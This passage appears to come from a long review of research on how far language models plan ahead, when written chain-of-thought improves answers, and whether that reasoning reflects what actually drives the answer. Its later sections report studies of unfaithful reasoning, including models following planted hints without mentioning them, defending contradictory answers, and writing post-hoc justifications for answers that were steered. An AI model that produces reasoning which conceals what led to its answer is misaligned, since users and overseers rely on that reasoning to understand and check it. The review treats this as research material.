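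Hanna and Ameisen's test may have been too strict, because they kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while comparing the two versions of the line. This could have hidden any help the words themselves gave the model in reaching that rhyme.

The results suggest that, late in the line, most of these open models look back at the rhyme word and set up only the last few words. Nobody has explained why Gemma-3-27B uses the line break while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does not, but the difference shows that size alone isn't enough to produce this behavior.

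### How much of an answer is fixed before it starts

Outside poetry, researchers have mostly used probes. Apart from the choice of an animal, Dong and colleagues probed models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for five properties of their answers:

- how long the answer would be
- how many reasoning steps it would contain
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasons
- whether its answer would be correct
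- whether its verdict on a statement would match the facts

Probes could predict each property from the prompt with some success, and they also worked, though less well, on questions from a different dataset. When the researchers asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the models were much less accurate than the probes.

The researchers also applied the probes at later points in the answer for two properties, the choice of animal and the correctness of the answer. The probes were accurate early on, less accurate in the middle and more accurate again near the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model starts with an outline, then concentrates on the next few words, and finally returns to the plan. But they had trained the probes on activations from before the answer began, so the dip could also mean that the model stores the same information in a different form halfway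 through. The results don't show whether this information influences the answer.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a much shorter planning horizon during written reasoning. Across 12 kinds of task, the study probed Qwen3-32B and a smaller model trained for the purpose. One task was a version of parity in which the model counts a digit in a list instead of flips of a switch. This is a good test of planning because the last digit can reverse the answer, so a partial count doesn't reveal it.

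After the smaller model had written its count up to the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 51%, no better than chance. After the last digit, the probability was 97%. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 51% to 94% at the same point. If either model had silently counted ahead, the probe should have found the answer earlier.

On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning, but these predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond without any reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model has a rough impression of the answer at this stage, not a plan for reaching it.

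The same study suggests why Dong and colleagues could predict so much from the prompt. On the parity task, a probe could predict how long the reasoning would be, but only because a longer list takes longer to count. When the model had to find out whether two points in a network were connected, the length of the reasoning depended on the path between them, and the probe did poorly. A probe that predicts the length of an answer may therefore be measuring a property of the question. Similarly, a hard question makes a wrong answer more likely, whether or not the model has planned one.

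How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's activity contains about the tokens it will write later. On texts generated from artificial grammars, the activity mainly contained information about the next few tokens. In path-finding puzzles, which resemble the star graph, it contained comparatively more about distant tokens.

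### False first steps

A plan may also change as the model writes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, describe this with Bayes' rule. The probability that a model plans a response s after reading a prompt I is

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s).

The last factor, the prior, is how likely the response is for this kind of task in general. The other factor, P(I | s), measures how well the response fits this particular prompt. Yan and colleagues argue that human text differs slightly from what a model would write, which leaves the model less certain about what the prompt calls for. The prior therefore has more influence at the start, and the first words lean towards a typical response. As the model adds its own text, the context becomes more familiar, and the plan moves towards a response that fits the prompt.

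If this is right, a model may open with an average choice even though it could make a better one a few sentences later, and the early words would stay in the text. This would also explain why early probes predict distant words poorly, since the plan they detect may not be the one the model eventually follows.

Yan and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In one experiment, each model wrote 69 lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random people in Britain. The researchers measured how well a probe could use the model's vectors to predict a number eight tokens later. The predictions improved as the list grew, until they explained nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. But the models used greedy decoding, which can produce repetitive lists. A probe could predict a repeating list even if the model had no plan, just as it could predict the even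 numbers.

The second experiment had a known right answer. Each model read 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and continued the list. The researchers then gave it only its own 64 numbers and asked it to continue again. These are the averages of Llama's first new number:

| True average | After numbers from the bell curve | After its own numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 |
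| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 |

In the first three rows, Llama started too low after the outside numbers and came closer to the true average after its own. At −30, its own numbers increased the error. For Qwen, the difference between the two conditions was never large enough to rule out chance. The evidence for false first steps is therefore mixed even for lists of numbers, and Yan and colleagues did not test ordinary prose.

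### Plans that run over pages

A line of verse has around eight words, while the last chapter of a novel may depend on a detail from tens of thousands of words earlier. The closest study at a larger scale is by Pochinkov. As Hanna and Ameisen describe it, the study tried to decode a paragraph's topic from a model's activity just before the paragraph began. Even if the decoding succeeded, it would not meet either of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions without an intervention.

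The failures of probes on ordinary text also don't rule out longer plans, because a probe that tests for particular words would miss a plan that doesn't specify them. A writer can decide that a ship will turn away, for example, without choosing any of the words in the final scene.

Researchers have used interventions to study planning for rhymes and articles in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Newer frontier models may plan further ahead, since planning increased with model size in the Qwen family. Hanna and Ameisen think that reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own text, may also put more pressure on it to plan.

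An experimenter could use the harbour story to test for a longer plan. They would subtract the model's internal vectors for stories in which the ship comes in from those for stories in which it turns away, then add the difference just before the model describes the south lamp. A model that plans should then describe the south lamp as dark more often if the north lamp is burning, and as lit more often if the north lamp is dark. A model that merely associates turning away with darkness would describe the south lamp as dark in both cases.

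## Where written reasoning leads to better choices and where it does not

If a model's silent plans cover only a few words, it may have to write out its reasoning to make choices that depend on something further away. Writing gives the model more steps in sequence and keeps each result in the text for later use. This helps a great deal with some tasks, hardly helps with others, and makes a few kinds of answer worse.

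### The baseline from 2024

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, measured the benefit in two ways. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared written reasoning with immediate answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. They also ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions, telling each model either to think step by step or to answer at once. The published comparisons gave these averages:

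| Kind of task | Gain from written reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Symbolic tasks, such as sorting words | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logic | 6.9 |
| Everything else | 0.7 |

In the researchers' own tests, written reasoning raised scores by up to 66.9 points on school mathematics problems. It made little or no difference on questions about common sense or the meaning of a passage. It also brought no overall gain on a set of short-answer questions that require linking several facts. This is surprising because models often fail to link even two recalled facts when they don't write out their reasoning.

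MMLU is a large collection of exam questions on mathematical and other subjects. As much as 95% of the improvement from written reasoning on MMLU came from questions where either the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. This figure partly reflects how the models answered, since a question could be counted as mathematical because the response included a calculation.

Sprague and colleagues tested whether written reasoning helps models more with planning a solution or with carrying it out. They had models turn mathematics and logic problems into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. The model then answered immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or passed it to a program that could run it. On many of the problems, having a plan accounted for little of the gain. Working through it in writing helped much more, and running it as a program usually helped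 most. Written reasoning therefore mainly helped models carry out a calculation, not decide what to calculate. In the harbour story, deciding that the lamps matter may well be the harder part.

### What training with rewards has changed

The models in that study reasoned because they were prompted to. Developers have since trained models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the results in mathematics far exceed the 2024 baseline. For example, the current version of *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) mentions that OpenAI's AI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up".

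Users can switch reasoning on or off in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which allows a cleaner comparison. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates, after each step of a response, the chance that the response will end in a right answer. With reasoning on, the share of responses with a high chance at every step rose from 24% to 61%. Nearly all of the increase came from responses whose chance would otherwise never have become high, and little came from responses that started badly and recovered. The estimate includes the effect of everything the model has yet to write, so a high chance at the start doesn't mean the model had already computed the answer.

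Outside mathematics, the effect still depends on the question. According to *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, longer reasoning helps a model recognise what someone means in a social situation. It can hurt on questions about everyday physics, where the model sometimes abandons a correct first answer.

### Using evidence and gathering it

A decision often involves collecting evidence and then drawing a conclusion from it. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates these two steps with a game. Each of four buttons shows red or green when pressed. Three show red half the time, and the fourth shows red 90% of the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, without knowing how many there will be, and then names the biased button. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round.

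Working out which button is biased takes one small calculation per press. Each button starts with a 25% probability of being the biased one. A red multiplies the pressed button's odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Two reds from button A raise its probability to 1.8²/(1.8² + 3), about 52%. A green on the next press of A lowers it to about 18%.

The researchers measured inference by comparing each player's final guess with the best possible guess from the same evidence. They measured evidence gathering by how much worse that best guess was than the result of a near-optimal player who also chose which buttons to press. More reasoning greatly improved inference but only modestly improved evidence gathering. Models that reasoned little or not at all did about as well in long games as in short ones, so they made little use of the additional evidence.

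GPT-5 mini, the best model, named the right button roughly 61% of the time, about as often as the average of the 46 people who finished the experiment. The top quarter of the people did about 7 percentage points better. Some models drew better conclusions than people did, but none chose buttons as well as this top group.

Choosing a button is harder to break into steps than updating a probability. The player has to compare what each possible result would reveal, without knowing which buttons will be available next. The researchers themselves trained a separate program to find a good strategy rather than calculating the best one.

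Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, also found that models gather too little evidence. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models ten buttons with different average rewards and 50 presses to earn as much as possible. The models tried only about 25% of the buttons without written reasoning. When they reasoned in writing, the smallest model tried 40% and the two larger ones 65%. The models tended to keep pressing the best button they had found so far and leave the rest untested.

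The smallest model also copied whichever action appeared most often in the history, which is a very simple form of average choice. When the researchers filled the history with repeated presses of one button, the model chose that button up to 96% of the time, whatever the reward. The largest model mostly avoided this copying.

Correct reasoning did not guarantee a good choice. The researchers asked the largest model to use a standard method that adds a bonus to the scores of buttons it has rarely tried. The model identified the button with the highest score in 87% of cases. Yet when its calculation was right, it pressed the button with the best results so far nearly three times as often as the one with the highest score.

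Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning raised the share of buttons that the smallest model tried by 12 points. A reward for trying new buttons raised the share from 50% to 70%. Without written reasoning, the same training barely brought the model to the level it had reached by reasoning before training. The largest improvement came from a simple rule that made the models try every button once at the start. The largest model then played almost as well as the standard method, so its main difficulty had been gathering the evidence. However, these are small 2024 models, and 50 presses are too few to judge performance in the researchers' tests with 20 buttons.

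Reasoning can even make a model worse at looking things up. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where a model's reasoning led it to search to confirm what it already believed, while the same model without reasoning sent a neutral query and found the answer. In another case, the model reasoned that a document was inaccessible and never tried to open it. The paper presents these as examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

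### Looking ahead in a board game

In a game, the right move can depend on a position several moves away. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns. They chose this game because models are less likely to have memorised it than chess. For the 14 models with complete written reasoning, they had GPT-5 convert each of 9,696 pieces of reasoning into a tree of the moves and replies the model had considered.

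Models with larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also won more when the researchers set it to reason for longer, which is good evidence that the reasoning helped. The benefit came from considering more candidate moves. Once the researchers accounted for that number, looking further ahead did not predict more wins. The models' average maximum depth ranged from 1 to about 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves, while earlier research put human players at 4 to 6. These figures aren't fully comparable because the human depth comes from a fitted mathematical model, not from anything the players wrote.

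The researchers then tried to predict each move from its tree. One of their formulas gives a position the value

V = (1 − γ)h + γV′,

where h is how good the position looks by itself and V′ is its value after looking further ahead. When γ is 1, only the positions at the end of the search count, and when it is 0, the player ignores everything after the first move. For every model, the best-fitting γ was close to zero.

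Researchers deleted parts of the written reasoning of three models and had each model choose its move again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns, respectively. When they restored only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the decision changed in at most 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis made almost no further difference.

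The models therefore wrote out distant consequences but made little use of them when choosing a move. This may be sensible if their predictions become unreliable after a few moves, but it still leads to average choices in unusual positions, where a move that normally looks strong loses to a particular reply. The result covers only one game. The analysis also leaves out the newest commercial models that took part, including GPT-5, because only summaries of their reasoning are available.

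### What happens when a task has no clear procedure

The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* reported on the first version of the study by Li, Kargupta and colleagues. According to the article, models fell back on simple step-by-step strategies when tasks became ambiguous, while people switched between approaches. That version covered more than 170,000 pieces of model reasoning but only 54 human solutions.

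The current version reports different results, based on 192,212 pieces of reasoning from 18 models and 1,346 from people thinking aloud. GPT-4.1 scored each piece for 28 elements, such as checking a step or setting a goal. After an adjustment for length, people used 41% fewer elements on open-ended problems than on well-defined ones, and models used 26% fewer.

Models and people differed most clearly in how much they checked their work. Models checked much less on open-ended problems than on other problems, while people checked about as much on both. On open-ended problems, people also paid slightly more attention to their goals and the limits of their knowledge, while models paid less. The researchers think training on checkable answers may have taught models to check only where they can recompute a result. But their direct comparison with people covers only 30 problems, and people thinking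 aloud may leave out steps they find obvious.

How the reasoning begins also seems to matter. On diagnosis problems, 45% of the models' traces began by working forward from the given facts, but the traces that succeeded tended to begin by picking out the relevant details. A model that starts building a solution before noticing what is unusual about the case may solve the usual version of the problem instead.

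### Patterns that are hard to put into words

Psychologists have found tasks that people perform worse when they think aloud. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on six such tasks. In the first, a hidden set of rules generates strings of letters. The model sees 15 of these strings and judges whether a new one follows the same rules. Half of the new strings have one letter changed, so guessing would score 50%.

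| Model | Immediate answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, scored 57.7% on a smaller set where GPT-4o scored 94% by answering immediately. The models differ, so the drop in GPT-4o's own score when it reasoned first is better evidence that reasoning lowered accuracy.

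The second task was to match a photograph of a face to another picture of the same person among five candidates. All six models tested did worse with written reasoning. The five candidates shared seven features, including age group, eye colour and hair type, so a description using only those features would fit all of them equally well. A model that relied on that description could only give each candidate a probability of 20%. In terms of the log-loss derivation, the description is a summary that omits the information needed to identify the person, even though the image still contains it.

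In the third task, models learned to label items that followed a simple rule with exceptions. Written reasoning increased the number of rounds they needed to learn the labels by up to 331%. People who explain a pattern to themselves have the same trouble, because explaining draws attention to the general rule.

On the other three tasks, reasoning makes people perform worse, but it did not do so for models. It helped models recognize contradictions, which they had done no better than chance without it. It also helped them choose between options with many features, probably because models can keep a long list in their context while people forget parts of it. It made little difference when they judged how far a glass of water can tilt.

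In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models records of chess, card and dice games that mixed ordinary rules with invented ones, and asked them to state the rules. Most models got more than 90% of the ordinary rules right. On one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25%.

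In one poker game, five consecutive prime numbers beat three of a kind. OpenAI's o3 reasoned for more than two minutes but missed this rule. It concluded that hands with more distinct cards win, and it fell back on the standard poker ranking to break ties.

The comparison is uneven because some of the reasoning models were much smaller than the models they were compared with. The DeepSeek reasoning model, for example, had 32 billion parameters, a small fraction of DeepSeek-V3's size. Jin and colleagues also improved accuracy without retraining the models, by giving the reasoning more structure and limiting its length. This suggests that the problem was how the models reasoned, and that reasoning can work on such tasks.

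The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an inverted U, in which accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer and then falls. The fall doesn't prove that length is the cause, because harder questions tend to attract longer reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) provides somewhat stronger evidence that it is. On questions about what other people believe, long reasoning was associated with wrong answers, and limiting its length reduced the problem.

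### How errors accumulate, and what a check can do

A long chain of reasoning has many chances to go wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and a single mistake spoils the answer, then a 100-step chain succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Jin and colleagues argue that reasoning has a best length. In their mathematical model, each step removes part of the remaining error and adds some noise, and they conclude that the expected error first falls and then rises. But if every step has the same quality and influence, an average squared error of E before a step becomes aE + b after it, where a and b are fixed. Repeating that step can only move the error in one direction. For the error to fall and then rise, later steps must differ from earlier ones, for example by being noisier.

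Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, assume that later steps are indeed worse, because attention finds the current state less reliably as the reasoning grows. In their model, the error rate at step d is a starting rate plus an amount proportional to d. The chance of completing m steps without a mistake is then at most

exp(−ε₀m − km(m + 1)/2),

where ε₀ is the starting rate and k is the increase per step. A starting rate of 2% and an increase of 0.1 points per step reproduce their figures for GPT-4o. At 30 steps the formula gives about 34%, compared with 55% if the error rate had stayed at 2%.

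The data come from puzzles like the cup game, except that the model has to find the moves that turn one arrangement into another. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed at least 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. Longer puzzles have more possible moves to search through, so some of the decline may come from the search rather than from losing track of the arrangement. Across 12 models, those using written reasoning solved 17% to 42% of the puzzles, while those that could use outside programs solved 76% to 94%.

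A check changes the calculation. Suppose that the model checks every step, always accepts a correct one, and catches a fraction c of the wrong ones, which it then redoes. With an error rate e per attempt, the chance that an accepted step is wrong becomes

e(1 − c) / (1 − ec).

For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the results are:

| Share of wrong steps that the check catches | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
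|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

A reliable check at the end can also help. If the model can recognise a right answer and start again after a wrong one, it will succeed within five independent attempts 90% of the time. Five attempts could take up to 500 steps, whereas checking each step means redoing only about one of the 100, in addition to the checks themselves.

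These gains depend on the check finding mistakes in the first attempt. If the model applies a rule incorrectly, it may also approve every step that follows from that error, and c is then close to zero. An outside test is more useful in such cases, because a program can run code or recalculate a sum without relying on the model's assumption about the answer.

The calculation also assumes that one wrong step ruins the result. In a story or a piece of advice, a poor sentence may do little damage, or a later one may make up for it. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude open-ended writing from their predictions for this reason.

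### Stories, advice and designs

There is little evidence on whether written reasoning helps with open-ended work. Sprague and colleagues note that researchers seldom use it in tests with long answers, and most of their questions had a short or multiple-choice answer. Their one test with long answers was BiGGen Bench, which covers planning and several kinds of reasoning. They asked models either to respond directly or to plan the response first. A second model, which did not see the plan, scored each response from 1 to 5. Planning slightly increased the share of responses that scored at least 4.

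This is weak evidence about fit, because a generally competent answer could score 4 even if it overlooked something unusual in the request. The models were also built before reinforcement learning on reasoning became common, so newer ones may gain more.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues tested whether a different kind of reasoning helps. For each type of problem, they wrote instructions based on the order of steps in successful reasoning. For a dilemma, the model had to identify the values in conflict, list possible resolutions and work out where each would lead. The five strongest of their 15 models improved by 18.8 points on dilemmas, 8.4 points on case analyses and 2.0 points on design problems, though the last gain was small enough to be chance. Weaker models often did worse with the instructions, particularly on design.

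Most of these problems had no correct answer, so GPT-4.1 judged each response against one by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A response might have scored better because it resembled another model's typical answer. The instructions raised GPT-4.1's scores for responses to dilemmas, but this doesn't show that the advice suited the person's circumstances. The researchers did not test the instructions on creative writing.

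It is also uncertain whether reasoning makes open-ended answers more varied. In Schmied and colleagues' games, reasoning led models to try more buttons, but trying several options in turn is different from giving different answers to different people. The experiment by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras suggests that something other than written reasoning made Olmo 3's answers alike, but it doesn't show that reasoning can make answers more varied.

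Software tests usually check what the code does, so a badly suited design can pass them. In the example of the shop that stores prices in pence, reasoning would help if it led the agent to check the contributor guide for how prices are stored. Reasoning at length about discounts wouldn't help if the agent still assumed that prices were in pounds.

### Separable steps and checkable results

Written reasoning helps most on tasks where the model can work in small steps, each written result contains everything the next step needs, and results can be checked. Checking lets the model correct itself and lets developers reward good reasoning during training.

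A task may have only one of these two properties. Whether a string of letters follows a hidden rule has a right answer, but a model that tries to state the pattern in words may lose what it had picked up from the examples. A dilemma is easy to divide into values, options and consequences, but nothing confirms that the model weighed them properly.

Open-ended choices often lack both. Whether a sentence in a story works can depend on many others, and no test shows that an ending was the right one for the chapters before it. Even when a choice divides into steps, the model has to identify those steps. It can work out in writing whether the two lamps agree if the prompt asks about them, but if the prompt asks only for the last chapter, the model must first identify the lamps as relevant. If it doesn't, it can reason carefully about the captain, the weather and the crew, then bring the ship into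 the harbour without considering the lamps, and a check of its reasoning would find no mistakes.

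## Whether the choice is made in the written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, it may be using the text to work out the answer, or it may have already settled on an answer and be writing a justification for it. In the second case, a model that starts from the typical answer will argue for that answer.

Researchers tell the two apart by changing the reasoning or by looking inside the model before it starts:

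| Test | If the model works out the answer by writing | If it decided beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the reasoning, then ask for the answer | Accuracy falls | The answer stays the same |
| Insert a mistake into the reasoning | The answer follows the mistake | The answer stays the same |
| Probe the model before the first word | The probe does little better than guessing | The probe predicts the answer |

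Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran early tests of this kind on Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or reworded it. The answer depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues offer a theory of when the text must matter. One pass through a transformer stays within TC⁰, the problems that shallow circuits can solve. A fixed number of passes stays there too, because joining a few shallow circuits end to end gives another shallow circuit. The *ceiling* of a task is the best accuracy that any such circuit can reach on it:

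ceiling = max P[C(x) = y(x)],

where x is a random input, y(x) is the right answer, and C can be any circuit up to a chosen depth and size. Without those limits, a circuit could simply store every answer.

Suppose each instruction in the cup game is a random rearrangement of all five cups, and the model has to give the whole final arrangement. A random guess is right 1 time in 120. A shallow circuit can be right at most about 1 time in 60. Every rearrangement amounts to either an odd or an even number of swaps, so counting the odd ones rules out half of the possible results. If the game uses only the 60 even rearrangements, counting rules out nothing, and the circuit's ceiling is no better than a guess. Adding up numbers on a clock with 60 positions also has 60 possible answers, but the ceiling there is 100% because the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

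He and colleagues prove three theorems about any transformer, regardless of its training. The first, *Necessity*, is that accuracy can't exceed the ceiling if the finished reasoning is replaced with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler or a copy of the question. This is because the replacement and the answer together take only a fixed number of passes.

*Depth* examines whether a shallow imitator can reproduce a model's reasoning. Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right on a task where shallow computation can get at most 50%. The imitator's distribution of texts must then differ from the model's by at least 0.4, on a scale from 0 (the same texts equally often) to 1 (no texts in common). Successful reasoning on such a task therefore has to build on itself over more and more rounds as the input grows, and no training method can compress it into a few words.

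Under *Locality*, a shallow circuit must be able to compute the answer from the question and the finished reasoning, because the model produces the answer in one more pass. Any long sequential computation therefore has to happen while the model writes the reasoning.

None of the three theorems requires the text to be readable or true. They would still hold if a model recorded its intermediate results in a private code or surrounded them with false explanations. The theorems are proved, but the low limits for the cup games hold only if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which is unproven.

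### Erasing, cutting and shuffling the reasoning

He and colleagues trained small transformers on the game with 60 even rearrangements. Models that wrote down the arrangement after every instruction were always right, even with 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced the written arrangements with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models that had also been trained with reinforcement learning fell to the same level, from 71–80%.

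These figures match the theory, but the drop alone doesn't show that the task needed written steps. Erasing the text also reduced models to guessing on the clock sums, which a model can solve in a single pass. The models had learned to read the answer from their own text and had no other way to find it.

Models trained to answer immediately give a better comparison. They solved the clock sums with 128 numbers, but they failed at the cup game when the list of instructions was too long for the number of layers they had. With two layers they could follow about the first 8 instructions, with four about 30, and with eight about 110. Each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number of instructions, so deeper models followed more instructions per layer.

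Training also limited what the models could do. On another task, models without written steps could have reached 100% but reached only 25%, because training didn't find the method. Models trained to write down only some of the arrangements never did better than guessing. A lack of layers can't explain that failure where the gaps between the written arrangements were short, because a four-layer model can follow 30 instructions in one pass.

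The researchers then tested four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition mathematics problems. They let each model finish its reasoning, edited the text and made the model answer immediately. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered the models' scores on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. The score of Qwen3-32B, the largest model, fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 one.

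Cutting the reasoning short showed when the answer became available. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME:

| Share of the reasoning kept | Right answers | Problems whose answer already appears in the kept text |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 38% |
| 75% | 60% | 68% |

The model was rarely right before the answer appeared in its text. If it had decided at the start, it should have been right much more often than it was with only a quarter of the reasoning.

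Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Their order may still have mattered when the model wrote them, because the shuffling came after the reasoning was finished, when the model only had to find the sentence with the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing all the text, although the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts.

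He and colleagues warn against reading too much into such a drop. They construct two transformers that write identical reasoning and always answer correctly. When that reasoning is shuffled, one still makes no mistakes, while the other, which ignores any text that departs from its usual format, does little better than guessing. So a model can fail on shuffled text even if the answer is still easy to find there.

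The losses from erasing should also be interpreted with some caution, because nobody knows how well a model could do on MATH-500 or AIME without written reasoning. A model trained to reason first has had little practice at answering directly. When the researchers described the cup game to Qwen3 models in words, as rotations of an object, Qwen3-32B got 62% right after four rotations with its full reasoning. Without reasoning, no Qwen3 model scored above 3%, even on the versions that can be solved in one pass. Four steps are few for a model with dozens of layers, so the models probably lacked the training to do it. GPT-6 Astra's success on a different set of competition mathematics problems, without any written reasoning, also suggests that the open models' low scores don't reflect a general limit on such problems.

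### Hints that models follow but don't mention

Other experiments seem to show the opposite, that the model makes up the reasoning after choosing an answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as a suggested answer. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned them. This reasoning was not *faithful*, the term researchers use for reasoning that reflects what led to the answer.

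Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with models trained to reason, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 questions and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The exact rates depend on how responses are classified, since three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 responses.

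The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that defend the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did this less often, but still did it.

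However, a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove that it had decided before it began to write. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that an explanation can be incomplete without being false, and that an unmentioned hint can still affect the answer through the reasoning. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a hint can slightly bias each of the many small choices a model makes as it writes, such as which consideration to bring up next.

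Small biases add up quickly. Suppose a model weighs 11 considerations, each equally likely to favour either of two answers, and goes with the majority. If a hint raises the chance that each consideration favours the hinted answer from 50% to 60%, the model will choose that answer about 75% of the time. It would be making the choice in its written reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions the hint.

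The difficulty of using a hint also matters. Dhoot replicated earlier work by Emmons and colleagues on 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without saying so, but they hardly ever followed hints that required a calculation. They may have been unable to do the calculation without writing it down, or they may have ignored the harder hints.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends treating written reasoning more as a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning than as an account of the model's thinking. METR argues that a scratchpad can be useful to a reader even if it doesn't record everything that influenced the answer.

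### Answers that probes can read in advance

Probes provide more direct evidence of early decisions. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They tried to predict each answer from the model's internal vectors just before it began to reason. The last column gives the chance that the probe scored a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is a guess. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

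| Question | Accuracy, immediate answer | Accuracy, written reasoning | Probe before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Is this statement about sport plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

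The probe was almost perfect where reasoning added nothing and weakest where reasoning added the most. For the other four models, it scored only 0.69 to 0.78 on the logic questions.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the models' internal vectors towards the other answer while the models wrote their reasoning. This reversed answers more often than random changes of the same size did. Sometimes the reasoning included a false claim to support the new answer, such as saying that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. But the push continued throughout the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began. The same method reversed few answers in a model trained to reason.

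Written reasoning can also change an answer the model already had. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with an argument for the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though the models didn't need their reasoning for those questions.

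Reasoning models sometimes decide early about actions too. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied the decision to call a tool, an outside program such as a search engine. A probe could often detect this decision before the reasoning began. Changing the internal vectors reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the model often wrote a justification for the new decision instead of arguing against it. Similarly, the agent in the shop example might decide not to open the contributor guide and then write a reason why it doesn't need to.

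### Why the answer depends on the question

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found both patterns in the same models. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B exam questions from MMLU, which mostly require recall, and harder science questions from GPQA Diamond. As the reasoning progressed, they predicted the final answer from the model's internal vectors. They also stopped the model partway and made it answer, and had another model judge from the text alone whether the first model had reached a conclusion.

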